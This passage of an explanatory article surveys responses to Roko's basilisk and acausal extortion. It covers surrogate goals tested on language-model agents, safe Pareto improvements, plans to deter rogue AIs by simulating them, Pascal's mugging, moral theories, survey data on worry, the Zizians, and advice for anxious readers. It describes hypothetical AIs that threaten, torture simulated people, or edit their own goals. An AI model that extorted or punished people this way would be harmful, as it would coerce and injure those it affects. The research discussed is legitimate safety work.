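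Blackmail raises a further difficulty because the fair payment is zero. If the blackmailer loses nothing by punishing, any positive probability of paying a $1,000 demand gives it an expected gain, so the rule becomes complete refusal. If punishing carries a loss, the target can pay with a probability of up to *k*/(*g* + *k*), the threshold at which threats become worthwhile, without rewarding the blackmailer. For Bob, who gains 100 from payment and loses 10 by punishing, that is about 9 per cent. But paying that often would reduce Alice's expected loss under threat only from 50 to about 47.

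The rule stops tolerating honest disagreement when the person facing a demand thinks she owes nothing. A demander who believes it is owed $5.10 rather than $5 still gets 98 per cent of its deals, but one who believes it is owed 10 cents gets none from somebody who thinks she owes nothing. A benevolent AI might sincerely regard donations as people's fair contribution to a project that saved them, but under the rule a donor who thought she owed nothing would still always refuse.

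Kokotajlo has suggested a broader safeguard, in which part of the agent learns to recognise exploitation and applies a nearly absolute rule against letting others exploit the agent. A cleverer opponent might find a demand that this part fails to recognise as exploitation. Opponents may also have adopted equally rigid rules for the same reasons, and punish the agent even though they gain nothing by it. Kokotajlo accepted that the agent would then be very unhappy, although nobody would have exploited it.

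### Surrogate goals

If some threats will fail and be carried out anyway, the target would prefer them to be harmless. In 2016, Oesterheld proposed a way to arrange this, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. Tobias Baumann published the idea in 2017 and called it a surrogate goal.

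A surrogate goal is an extra aim that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of something that matters. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats and changes herself so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob, an extortionist, can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still hand over her money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere and she stays alive.

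Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a commercial example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business unless the business leaves the local market. The owner has delegated such decisions to an AI agent and tells it to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on the adverts.

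Suppose that leaving the market would cost the owner $400 and bring the rival $300, that the adverts would do $1,000 of damage, and that the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats.

| | Threat to run adverts | Threat to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's expected loss from giving in | $240 | $240 |
| Owner's expected loss from refusing | $400 | $0 |
| Owner's total expected loss | $640 | $240 |
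| Rival's expected gain | $140 | $140 |

The rival does equally well with either threat, because both gain it $300 in 60 per cent of cases and lose it $100 in the rest. The owner saves $400, all of it from threats that fail. If his agent always gave in, the surrogate goal would save him nothing, and he would still lose his place in the market.

A rival that does equally well with either threat might stick with the adverts. The owner can give the rival a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advert threat. If the agent gave in 59 per cent of the time, the adverts would be worth only $136 to the rival, and burning money would be the better threat. But this also changes how the agent responds to a rival that has never heard of surrogate goals.

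Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave the threatener no better or worse off. A surrogate that makes threats less profitable may lead threateners to punish people for adopting it by targeting what those people originally cared about, while one that makes threats more profitable attracts more of them. Baumann acknowledges in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the target may not have the information needed to get this balance right. Suppose the rival privately knows that the adverts would also lead to a lawsuit, bringing the full cost of running them to $500. It would then lose $20 on average by threatening to run them, so it would leave the owner alone. Once the owner's agent cares about burnt money, the rival has a cheap threat worth $140, and the owner's expected loss rises from nothing to $240. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this kind of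 hidden cost, which might also come from damage to the threatener's reputation.

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes it is real. Someone who has just acquired a horror of platinum spheres has good reason to hide it, so she should announce the change before making it. An AI could let others inspect its code, or have the goal from the beginning. A human cannot easily do either, and Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change what they care about. Surrogate goals are therefore a proposal for AIs and offer little help to a reader frightened by Roko's argument.

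Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models could follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount, and checked whether the agent responded to both in the same way. Simply explaining the idea to the model worked poorly, but a three-step procedure worked much better. One prompt asked whether the text contained a threat to burn money, a second translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and a third asked for a response to the translation. Each prompt ran in a new context, because the model might be less willing to give in if its context showed that the original threat was harmless. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, matched the responses to the two kinds of threat about as well but had more side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5,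 a very old model. For the approach to work, a threatener must also be confident that the agent will respond in the right way.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar decoy and rejected it. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he imagines an AI that regards a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the worst thing that could exist. The AI would notice that nobody would make such a paper unless the AI cared about it. It would therefore remove the goal from itself or its successors, and extortionists would return to their old target. Baumann replies that the AI could also care about keeping its goals, and that an updateless agent would not need to change its goals because it could follow a policy of acting as if it had the extra one.

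### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A safe one is a change to how agents bargain that does this whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents don't have to agree on what deal is fair, or even on what would happen without a deal.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people may jointly tell their representatives to ignore some strategies or to value the outcomes differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that some such instructions make everyone better off, without any estimate of how likely the representatives are to play a given way. They also prove that, under specific assumptions about how representatives play, finding these instructions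 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken. The payoffs on the left are for the original game and those on the right are for a replacement game, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| First player, second player | Original game | Replacement |
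|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players might not agree to an ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The toss is worth 3 to each, but a player who expects to dare while the other swerves already expects 5. The replacement game avoids this objection. Every payoff in it is half the old payoff plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem with less at stake. If they would have crashed, each loses 2 instead of 9. If one would have won, she still gets 5, and the loser gets 3 instead of 1.

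In the replacement game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and both have promised in advance what they will do in the original game for each pair of answers. The original game also lets the second player concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would never concede without an agreement, because swerving always gives him more. But conceding creates 8 units to share, so if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives him 3. If both write "dare", they choose at random, actually crashing with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerving, for an average of −2 each. Removing the crashes would spare the players harm, but it would also change the game, and a player might then dare more often.

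The result assumes that players never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), also by Oesterheld and Conitzer, examines how to infer improvements from such assumptions. The players must also be able to make binding promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can verify afterwards. In their 2026 paper, they let players destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. With the outsider's help, a safe improvement exists in nearly every game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

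Joint promises leave open whether each agent, acting alone, would want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers agents that act through programs able to respond to one another. A change *f* to the original pair of programs *p* is safe if *U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*) for both agents and every possible *p*, and at least one agent gains in at least one case. In the paper's method, called renegotiation, each program starts with its original demands. If these would lead to conflict and both programs can renegotiate, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match.

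According to DiGiovanni, the 2024 paper gives conditions under which each agent prefers to use the method, and no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. For instance, if two AIs each demand 60 per cent, each can be sure of getting at least the 40 per cent it would have got by conceding.

This protection could encourage greed, because an AI that loses little from a clash has less reason to keep its demands moderate. The other side will anticipate this and agree to renegotiate only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and DiGiovanni treats how to ensure that as an open question. Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee is also limited. It compares the new instructions only with telling representatives to play the original game as well as they can, so some other instruction might have served one of the players better.

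All of this work relies on agents being able to verify commitments, which can also make extortion easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that an aggressive commitment is more attractive if opponents can confirm it is genuine, as Alice could with Bob's.

When a commenter on the 2026 agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves, DiGiovanni replied that they probably would, but that he worries people or early AIs might mistakenly rule it out first. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everybody, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could never adopt one.

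### Leaving the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals

After rejecting the decoy, Yudkowsky proposed that an early AI should not represent the worst outcomes at all. He calls a catastrophe worse than human extinction "hyperexistential". An AI that knows exactly what humans value therefore also knows what they would most hate. If somebody extorts it, that knowledge identifies the most effective threat. A fault that reversed the sign of its goals would be equally disastrous, because the AI would pursue the worst outcome as efficiently as it had pursued the best.

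Arbital recommends building early AIs to carry out limited tasks, without a full account of human values. Such an AI could learn from examples in which people had labeled death and everything worse than death simply as "bad". Suppose that death counts as a loss of 100 and prolonged torture as a loss of 10,000. An AI that used these values would give up as much as 10 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of torture. An AI that scored both as 100 would give up at most 0.1, so a threatener would gain nothing by raising the threat from death to torture.

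The AI could still be threatened with death, and a threatener could approach its human overseers, who know that torture is worse. The AI might also make terrible choices when the difference matters. One commenter pointed out that it would be indifferent if it had to choose between extinction and something worse, and would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another doubted that the knowledge can be separated in this way, because learning that someone values being free of pain already involves comparing it with being in pain.

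The proposal is hard to reconcile with CEV, which requires an AI to work out human values in full. But Arbital's advice applies to the first generation of powerful AIs, so an AI pursuing CEV might come later, when people understand extortion better.

### A norm against inverting values

Threatening to bring about what someone values least amounts to inverting their values. Yudkowsky has suggested that children in dath ilan, the unusually cooperative society of his fiction, might learn a rule to destroy everyone who inverts other people's values, but without inverting those people's values in return.

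If a target refuses to give in, the threatener gains nothing, but a norm with enforcers can also make the threatener lose something for trying. Suppose Bob would gain 100 by threatening Alice, who is certain to give in. If he has more than a one in ten chance of losing 1,000 to the enforcers, he should expect to lose overall by making the threat. The norm therefore also protects targets who cannot trust themselves to refuse.

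Enforcers would struggle to detect acausal extortion, however. Bob sends no message and punishes no one if Alice gives in, so a successful threat leaves no evidence outside his code. Members of the society would also need to agree what counts as inverting somebody's values, or they might end up like the two AIs with different definitions of bullying. Baumann's warning about measures that hurt threateners also applies, because a powerful threatener could punish people for joining. Like the norms Critch expects among distant civilisations, this one does least to restrain an agent strong enough to ignore everyone else.

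### Deterring an AI by simulating it

The second half of Yudkowsky's rule forbids threatening the threatener, an obvious response to extortion. Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of this response in 2007. Roughly, people would commit in advance to having any friendly AI they built simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead, and treat those that turned against humanity worse than those that cooperated. As in Matolcsi's later scheme, a real rogue AI would have a reason to behave well in case it was one of the simulated ones.

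Nelson thought people could take advantage of moving first. A LessWrong user replied that the rogue AI could remove this advantage if, before looking at the outside world, it made itself unable to understand such threats. Anybody who simulated it would discover this and see that threatening it was pointless. People could insist on punishing it anyway, and an AI that foresaw this might decide to keep its ability to understand threats. This is another commitment race, and the proposal doesn't determine who would win.

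Others later reworked the plan as a bargain in which friendly AIs would give something to rogue AIs in the worlds that friendly AIs control, and rogue AIs would spare people in theirs. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for sparing humanity is one such bargain. *Message to Any Future AI* puts the argument in a document meant for an AI to read. It suggests that the AI may be in a test of its benevolence, inside nested simulations with an unknown number of levels, so an AI that seemed to have escaped one test could still be in another. It asks the AI to keep humans alive, which would take only a small part of the AI's resources.

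A plan that relies on punishment repeats the wrong it is supposed to prevent. If simulated AIs can suffer, people would be creating minds and hurting some of them to influence others, much as Roko's AI would. Having a good purpose doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Roko's AI had one too. A defender could answer that the donors Roko's AI would punish had attacked nobody, whereas a rogue AI is about to kill everyone, and most people accept threatening would-be murderers with prison. But prison punishes the person who committed the murder. The simulated AI has harmed no real human, and it would be punished to change the behaviour of a different AI that it will never meet.

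Yudkowsky refuses to look for ways to invert an opponent's values because he doesn't want reality to fill up with agents that do so. An AI built to threaten rogue AIs would also need a detailed understanding of what other minds hate most, and a mistake in its goals could lead it to use that understanding against people.

Offering an AI rewards for not killing people avoids both objections, but whoever wins must be willing to hand over the reward. An agent that learns it can get planets by refraining from murder may also have found a new way to extort them. The exchange counts as trade only if the AI would have endangered people even when nobody was expected to offer a reward.

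### Leaving such dealings to a trustworthy AI

In 2010 Yudkowsky advised people to leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly AI. That advice extends naturally to threats. A person who follows it makes no concessions or commitments, and relies on the more capable AI to decide which demands deserve an answer. Humans are bad at judging whether a threat is real and can hardly bind their future selves, and she doesn't have to do either.

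Kokotajlo suggests that AIs could postpone the problem in a similar way, by not thinking in detail about what hostile agents are likely to commit to until they have studied bargaining and adopted a policy they have good reason to trust. Waiting lets other agents commit first, but an early commitment is useful only against someone who will take notice of it. If the AI is eventually going to decide to refuse threats, a threatener that predicts it accurately already knows this.

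The trustworthy AI has to exist before it can take over, and it may learn from the people it replaces how to respond to threats. Wei Dai thinks people set a poor example. He argues that they give in to unsupported threats of hell, that film heroes regularly give in to villains, and that governments negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better, and it would face threats unlike any that human evolution or history has prepared people for. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, because human societies mostly function despite these weaknesses and he expects AIs to handle threats better by default. He still considered the risk high enough to make it one of his main priorities.

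## Why the argument troubles some consequentialists and few other people

Most people who hear about the basilisk never ask how to resist it. The argument tends to trouble only people who hold several views at once, each respectable on its own.

People troubled by the argument usually decide each case by expected value. They put no effective limit on how bad an outcome can be, so a severe enough punishment can outweigh almost any doubt about whether it will happen. They think a superintelligence might treat its choice as linked to theirs, and might therefore punish them even when it no longer gains anything by doing so. They also have no separate rule against giving in to threats.

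A consequentialist can reject the argument by dropping any one of the views it depends on. If she chooses a general policy, she can refuse because good predictors tend to leave refusers alone. If losses have a limit, a low enough probability makes them negligible. An AI that considers only the causal effects of its choice has no reason to punish her. And if she never gives in to blackmail, she doesn't need to calculate the expected loss.

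Consequentialists are more likely than other people to hold this combination of views, because judging each act by its expected outcome leaves little room for a fixed rule about threats. But many consequentialists judge rules or policies instead of individual acts, and many others don't believe that an AI would punish anyone.

The belief about correlated choice concerns the AI, so the target doesn't have to reason that way herself. Alice pays Bob because leaving the money will cause him to spare her, and a follower of CDT would pay too. But someone who thinks updateless choice is rational will find it easier to believe that a superintelligence would choose that way.

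### Pascal's mugging

The problem with unlimited stakes is older than the basilisk. Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger replies that if there is even a one in 1,000 chance that he is honest, Pascal should accept a promise of 2,000 times the money. Pascal thinks such a large repayment is even less likely, so the mugger keeps raising his offer until he promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

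In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger claims to have powers from outside our world and threatens to use them to simulate and kill people unless he gets five dollars. The number of people is so large that the known universe doesn't have enough atoms to write it out in ordinary digits. All the quantities are finite, so objections to Pascal's wager that depend on the peculiarities of infinity don't apply.

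The mugger can make the threat worse just by naming a bigger number. Unless his victim's estimate of the probability that he is telling the truth falls at least as fast as the number rises, there will be some number at which she should pay. She should then pay again when he comes back with another story.

A simpler example shows how the main remedies work. Suppose that complying with a demand lowers a person's well-being by 1 unit and removes all risk, while refusing carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units.

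| How she decides | Expected loss if she complies | Expected loss if she refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 1 | 1,000 | Complies |
| Losses capped at 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | Refuses |
| Chances below 1 in 100,000 ignored | 1 | 0 | Refuses |

Both remedies work here, but they would not help someone who accepted Roko's rough probability of 1 in 500. With the same cap, she would still expect to lose 200 by refusing. To justify refusing, she would need to set the cap below 500 or ignore any danger with a probability of 1 in 500 or less, and few people would want to live by either rule.

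Estimates of the probability of such torture vary enormously. One LessWrong commenter listed what would have to happen before an AI tortured him. Enough of his brain's state would have to survive for the AI to recreate him, and the AI would have to consider it worthwhile. The AI would also have to be angry about his own actions specifically, and let anger or some other motive with no practical purpose govern its choice. Finally, no other powerful AI could step in to stop the waste. He put the probability of all this at about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100.

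At that probability, by plain expected value, refusing is better even when the punishment is a billion times as bad as complying, because the expected loss is a tenth of the loss from complying. But complying is better once the punishment is more than 10 billion times as bad. If a person sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be, lowering her probability estimate won't make refusing the better choice against every possible punishment, unless she lowers it to zero or lowers it further each time the punishment gets worse.

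### What the remedies cost

Someone who caps losses at 100,000 deaths has to count every larger disaster as a loss of 100,000. She would then choose a 99 per cent chance of a billion deaths over the certain deaths of 100,000 people, because she counts the first as an expected loss of 99,000 and the second as a loss of 100,000. A formula in which extra deaths matter less and less, but never stop mattering, leads to the same kind of mistake more gradually.

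An altruist must also decide what the cap applies to. If it applies to all the suffering in history, past wars and famines may already have used most of it up, so she will hardly care about the next one. If it applies separately to the effects of each act, she will regard one act that kills 200,000 people as half as bad as two that kill 100,000 each.

There is still a strong argument for limiting how large a loss can count. Suppose a consequentialist sets no limit and considers an endless series of possible threats. The first has a probability of 1/2 and a loss of 3, the second a probability of 1/4 and a loss of 9, and so on, with the probability halving and the loss tripling each time. The threats add 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and ever larger amounts to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If every act open to her carries a series of risks like this, she can't rank any act above another.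 She may therefore be unable to decide anything, even if nobody ever threatens her.

Ignoring small probabilities goes wrong when the same small risk comes up many times. Suppose a seat belt has a one in 200,000 chance of saving a driver's life on any given trip. A driver who ignores chances below one in 100,000 will never wear one. Over 40,000 trips, roughly two a day for 55 years, she has an 18 per cent chance of dying because she wasn't wearing one. She could assess all her trips together, but then she needs a rule about which risks belong together. If 100 possible AIs each have a one-in-a-million chance of punishing her, she can ignore each one separately but not the combined chance of about one in 10,000.

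The economist Robin Hanson suggested another remedy, treating a claim to be able to affect vast numbers of people as less likely in proportion to their number. If the mugger threatens ten times as many people, his story becomes ten times less probable, and the expected loss stays the same. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who followed this rule would have to reject a theory that implied they could affect enormous numbers of people, even if the evidence for it looked overwhelming.

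Hanson's proposal also does little against Roko's version of the threat, in which the AI punishes the target herself. She only has to believe that she may suffer a great deal, not that she has power over anyone else. The proposal is more useful when the AI threatens other people.

A consequentialist can reply that a rival agent might punish her for complying with the first, so the two threats offset each other. This defence, which began as the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, doesn't require her to change how she calculates. But if the possible losses are unlimited, even a slight difference between the probabilities of the two threats can defeat it.

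### Threats aimed at altruists

A kidnapper can get money from a mother by threatening her child, even if she would stay calm in the face of any danger to herself. An impartial altruist also cares about strangers, so an extortionist can coerce her by threatening to make anyone suffer.

Impartial concern for others makes a threat much easier to enlarge. Suppose torturing the target would count as a loss of 10,000 units. An AI could instead threaten to torture a million simulated strangers, which an impartial altruist would count as a loss of 10 billion units and a purely selfish person would ignore.

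The AI also no longer has to find or recreate the target, which removes one of the doubts about premise 3. Arguing that a copy of her would be somebody else doesn't help the target either, because she cares about other people's pain as much as her own. Such a threat could affect an altruist who expects to die long before the AI exists and doesn't believe she could survive as a simulation.

The demand can be as disturbing as the threat. The philosopher Bradley Monton imagines a stranger who hands someone a baby and asks her to torture it, claiming that this will prevent terrible suffering among a great many creatures in a distant galaxy. The claim is almost certainly false, but if the number of creatures is large enough and her doubt doesn't increase with it, maximising expected value requires her to torture the baby. Most people would take this as proof that the calculation is flawed.

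Caring about everyone also gives a consequentialist reasons to refuse. If altruists are known to pay, threateners have a motive to hold more people hostage, and she cares about those people too. The money she hands over may also have been worth far more to others than to her. If it would have done 100 times as much good for poor families as for her, then by her own standard complying sacrifices 100 times as much as it would if she cared only about herself. These considerations make compliance less attractive, but a threatener can outweigh them by naming more victims, unless she limits how much weight such numbers can have.

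Roko's version adds a difficulty for people who already agree with the AI about what they should do. The AI demands money for a cause they believe in, and Roko thought the best amount to give was nearly everything. Someone who gives that much has nothing to fear, and someone who sees no duty to give may find the demand absurd. But a person who thinks she ought to give everything and gives only a tenth may feel that the AI would have some justification for punishing her. Roko was in roughly this position when he wrote about the altruist's burden.

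### Why the threatener has to be a consequentialist too

Roko was describing the AI's ethics when he called the punishment "oh-so-very utilitarian". An AI with a firm rule against torturing people would not carry out the threat, however many donations it might bring in. An AI that punished people because they deserved it might also spare the donors, since they had given something to a good cause and harmed nobody.

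The AI must also judge whole policies by their outcomes, because if it judged each act separately, it would have no reason to carry out its threat. The target, however, is in most danger if she judges each act separately. She will then comply whenever complying looks better than risking the punishment, and an AI that predicts this has a reason to threaten her.

The argument works best when the AI and its target reason differently. If both judge acts one at a time, the AI won't punish. If both judge policies, the target can adopt a policy of refusing, and the outcome depends on how well the AI predicts her and which of them commits first. A reader frightened by the basilisk may have credited the AI with a kind of reasoning she could also use herself.

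### How other moral theories compare

The table compares how people with different moral views might respond to a demand from Roko's AI. A deontologist thinks some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. A virtue ethicist asks what a person of good character would do.

| Moral view | How she decides | What protects her | What could still make her give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal consequentialist | Compares the expected effects of paying and refusing | She expects the AI to see that punishing gains it nothing | Evidence that the AI has bound itself or chooses updatelessly |
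| Rule or policy consequentialist | Follows the rule or policy with the best expected results | A policy of refusing gives good predictors no reason to threaten her | A severe enough punishment combined with errors in prediction |
| Deontologist | Asks what she owes and what she must not do | She has no duty to obey an extortionist and may not harm others for one | Fear for herself, or a disaster large enough to override her rules |
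| Virtue ethicist | Asks what a brave and sensible person would do | Courage, and a sense of proportion about remote dangers | A danger that a sensible person would take seriously |

The causal consequentialist is less likely than other consequentialists to take the basilisk seriously, because she thinks a rational AI would leave her alone. But if she became convinced that an AI would punish her, she would have the least protection. In mechanical blackmail, for example, followers of causal decision theory always pay.

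The other two theories offer less protection than they may seem to. A deontologist who meets an armed robber usually hands over her wallet, and no common moral rule forbids it. She could give in to Roko's AI for the same reason. Her principles matter more if giving in means doing something wrong, such as helping to build a machine that will torture people. Even then, many deontologists accept that a rule can be broken when enough is at stake, so the large numbers in the argument can still matter to them.

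A brave person refuses to let a far-fetched threat control her life, but ignoring a real and serious danger is reckless. A virtue ethicist who appeals to courage therefore also has to judge whether the threat is far-fetched, using the same arguments about premises 1 to 5 as everyone else.

The argument can also frighten people with no moral theory. An egoist who accepts the premises and thinks her own pain could be almost unlimited may be as afraid as any utilitarian. The comparison with Pascal's wager fits her better than it fits an altruist, since Pascal appealed to his readers' own interests.

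Most people are probably untroubled by the argument mainly for reasons other than their ethics. They doubt that the AI will exist, that it could find them, or that it would bother to carry out its threat. They also don't usually let a remote chance of a vast loss decide what they do with their money. People who aren't consequentialists are less likely to feel that they owe the AI what it demands, and threats against distant strangers move them less.

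### Whether judging policies rescues the consequentialist

A consequentialist could keep her values but judge policies by their results instead of judging acts one at a time, and so adopt the policy "never give in". This is the most natural repair, and it explains why someone can accept correlated choice, care about everyone equally and still not fear the threat.

But committing to refuse works only up to a point. Take again the threat of a billion units at a probability of one in a million, and suppose the AI punishes only the 1 per cent of committed refusers it misreads. The expected loss from refusing falls from 1,000 units to 10, which is still more than the 1 unit lost by complying. If the punishment can grow without limit, refusing is the better policy only when the AI's predictions are perfect, as the earlier calculation of prediction errors showed.

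Judging policies and capping losses work better together. With a cap of 100,000, the same policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.001. At Roko's 1 in 500, its expected loss is 2, compared with 200 under case-by-case reasoning with the same cap. So she should still comply if complying means a loss of only 1, but giving up all her disposable income would presumably be a far larger loss.

Rule consequentialists have a slightly different defence. They ask which rule would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it, and a general rule of refusing to give in to threats would leave threateners with hardly any victims. Critics ask why anyone should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. Many rule consequentialists reply by allowing exceptions to prevent a disaster. Such exceptions are sensible for ordinary rules such as keeping promises, but here they would undo the protection,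 because a threatener could always threaten a disaster.

A policy consequentialist who wants to be safe from every threat therefore needs to add something to her theory. She could limit how much a single outcome can count, though she would have to accept the odd results of that limit. She could also treat refusal as a rule that no calculation can override, but then she would no longer be a pure consequentialist, at least about threats.

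### Who has actually worried

Roko thought somebody would take the threat seriously because, according to his post, one person at SIAI had already been so severely worried by the idea that they had terrible nightmares. The LessWrong user Gwern found it funny that outsiders claimed to know exactly whom the basilisk affected when they didn't know anyone it had affected.

The best figures come from a 2016 survey of 3,083 LessWrong users and people in related communities. About 1,500 of them answered the questions on the basilisk.

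| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | Yes | 5.1% |
| | Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 23.1% |
| | No | 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt anxious about it? | Yes | 8.8% |
| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 11.8% |
| | No | 79.4% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | Yes | 1.8% |
| | Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 3.7% |
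| | No | 94.5% |

The 5.1 per cent who called the argument correct were 75 people, eight of whom had said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. Surveys also tend to find that a few per cent of people will agree with almost anything. Only about half of the 75 thought such thought experiments were dangerous because of decision theory, so people who said Roko was right weren't necessarily afraid.

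In the survey, 804 people gave a length of time when asked for the longest they had spent worrying. Of these, 711 had worried for an hour or less, and many chose "a few seconds". Thirteen had worried for a month or more, including four who had worried for years. Many more people reported worry here than reported anxiety in the question about it, presumably because someone who felt uneasy about a problem for ten seconds may not call that anxiety.

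Autistic respondents were more likely to have been anxious about the basilisk, but people with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive–compulsive disorder, were much more likely to have been. This fits Raemon's impression that people are often already anxious before the argument becomes the focus of their anxiety.

The survey also bears on whether the threat makes people donate. Respondents who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, SIAI's successor, but they gave only about 5 per cent of the total, roughly their share of respondents. Among people who had ever worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10, far short of all their disposable income. The survey's organiser suspected that people who can worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general. A single respondent lying about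 a donation could have distorted these figures, so they are weak evidence, but they give no sign that the threat works.

The respondents chose to take part, and some badly frightened people may have avoided the section. LessWrong's readers may also be quite different ten years later. In 2023, Raemon reported about one worried new user a month, a steady but small number for a site of LessWrong's size.

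According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, about 100 of Raemon's acquaintances take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion. Some work on AI safety and others have ordinary jobs, and they hike, make music and see friends. Although they aren't a random sample, they are good evidence that believing in correlated choice doesn't by itself make people afraid.

### Ziz LaSota

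The best-known person to have described such a fear is Ziz LaSota, a blogger once part of the community around LessWrong in the San Francisco Bay Area. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

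Roko's AI would punish people for doing too little to bring about a good future, whereas LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for trying. Somebody who believed both threats would have no safe course. LaSota's version assumes that all the hostile AIs would act together, which nobody has given good reason to expect. Both threats target people who are trying to help.

Authorities have since described LaSota as the apparent leader of a group that outsiders call the Zizians, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths since 2022. The dead were a California landlord, the parents of one member, a US border agent and two people from the group. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven members were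 in jail in three states and that none of their cases had gone to trial.

Moise (2026) reported in November, in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, that prosecutors had not charged LaSota over any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty to federal charges of illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carry a sentence of up to 15 years. She will represent herself in that case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

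This doesn't show that fear of the basilisk led to violence. A blog post about a fear doesn't establish what its writer did later, or why other people acted as they did. Press reports also attribute to the group strong views on veganism, animal rights and gender identity, so AI was only one of its concerns. Many other people have worried about the basilisk, some for years, and they are not known for hurting anyone.

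### Advice for people in distress

Raemon suggests that a frightened reader first ask why she is thinking about the subject. She may be curious, or she may be responding to a real problem in proportion to its size. The question may also have started a spiral that no longer has much to do with finding an answer, or she may have been anxious for an unrelated reason and decided that acausal extortion was the cause. Raemon thinks the last two are more likely for someone who has been distressed for more than a week, and admits that they are hard to recognise in oneself.

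Someone who struggles to exercise at all could begin with a ten-minute walk. If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, Raemon, who isn't a doctor, recommends asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety, and guesses that such a condition plays a part in more than 30 per cent of cases lasting over a month. Anyone who feels at risk of harming themselves should contact a doctor, a crisis line or the emergency services straight away.

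One commenter pointed out that a patient can work on her anxiety about acausal trade without first teaching her therapist the theory behind it. She may have to try several therapists before finding one who suits her, and her needs may change later. For people who can't face the search, Raemon suggests self-help books based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the habits of thought that keep anxiety going.

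A worried person could also talk to friends, but they may laugh at the idea or grow tired of hearing about it. Raemon suggests asking a friend for one or two serious conversations, with the stated aim of understanding the problem well enough to move on. A friend is more likely to agree to something with a clear end. Meeting in person or by video is probably better than exchanging messages, because part of the purpose is to feel that life is still normal. If there are two conversations, a gap between them gives the worried person time to think over the first.

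Raemon suggests that people who can't stop thinking about the subject ask instead what cooperative civilisations would want from one another, as Critch does. This might direct their curiosity towards something less frightening, though it made at least one anxious reader slightly more afraid.

Some commenters disliked the advice to move on. One expected frightened readers to resent being asked to stop without proof that they are safe, and offered a better reason for stopping. The theory needed to settle every question about acausal trade doesn't exist yet, so a person can't reach certainty by thinking harder, and at some point she has to cope with not being able to find out more. People leave many important questions alone because they have no way to make progress on them.
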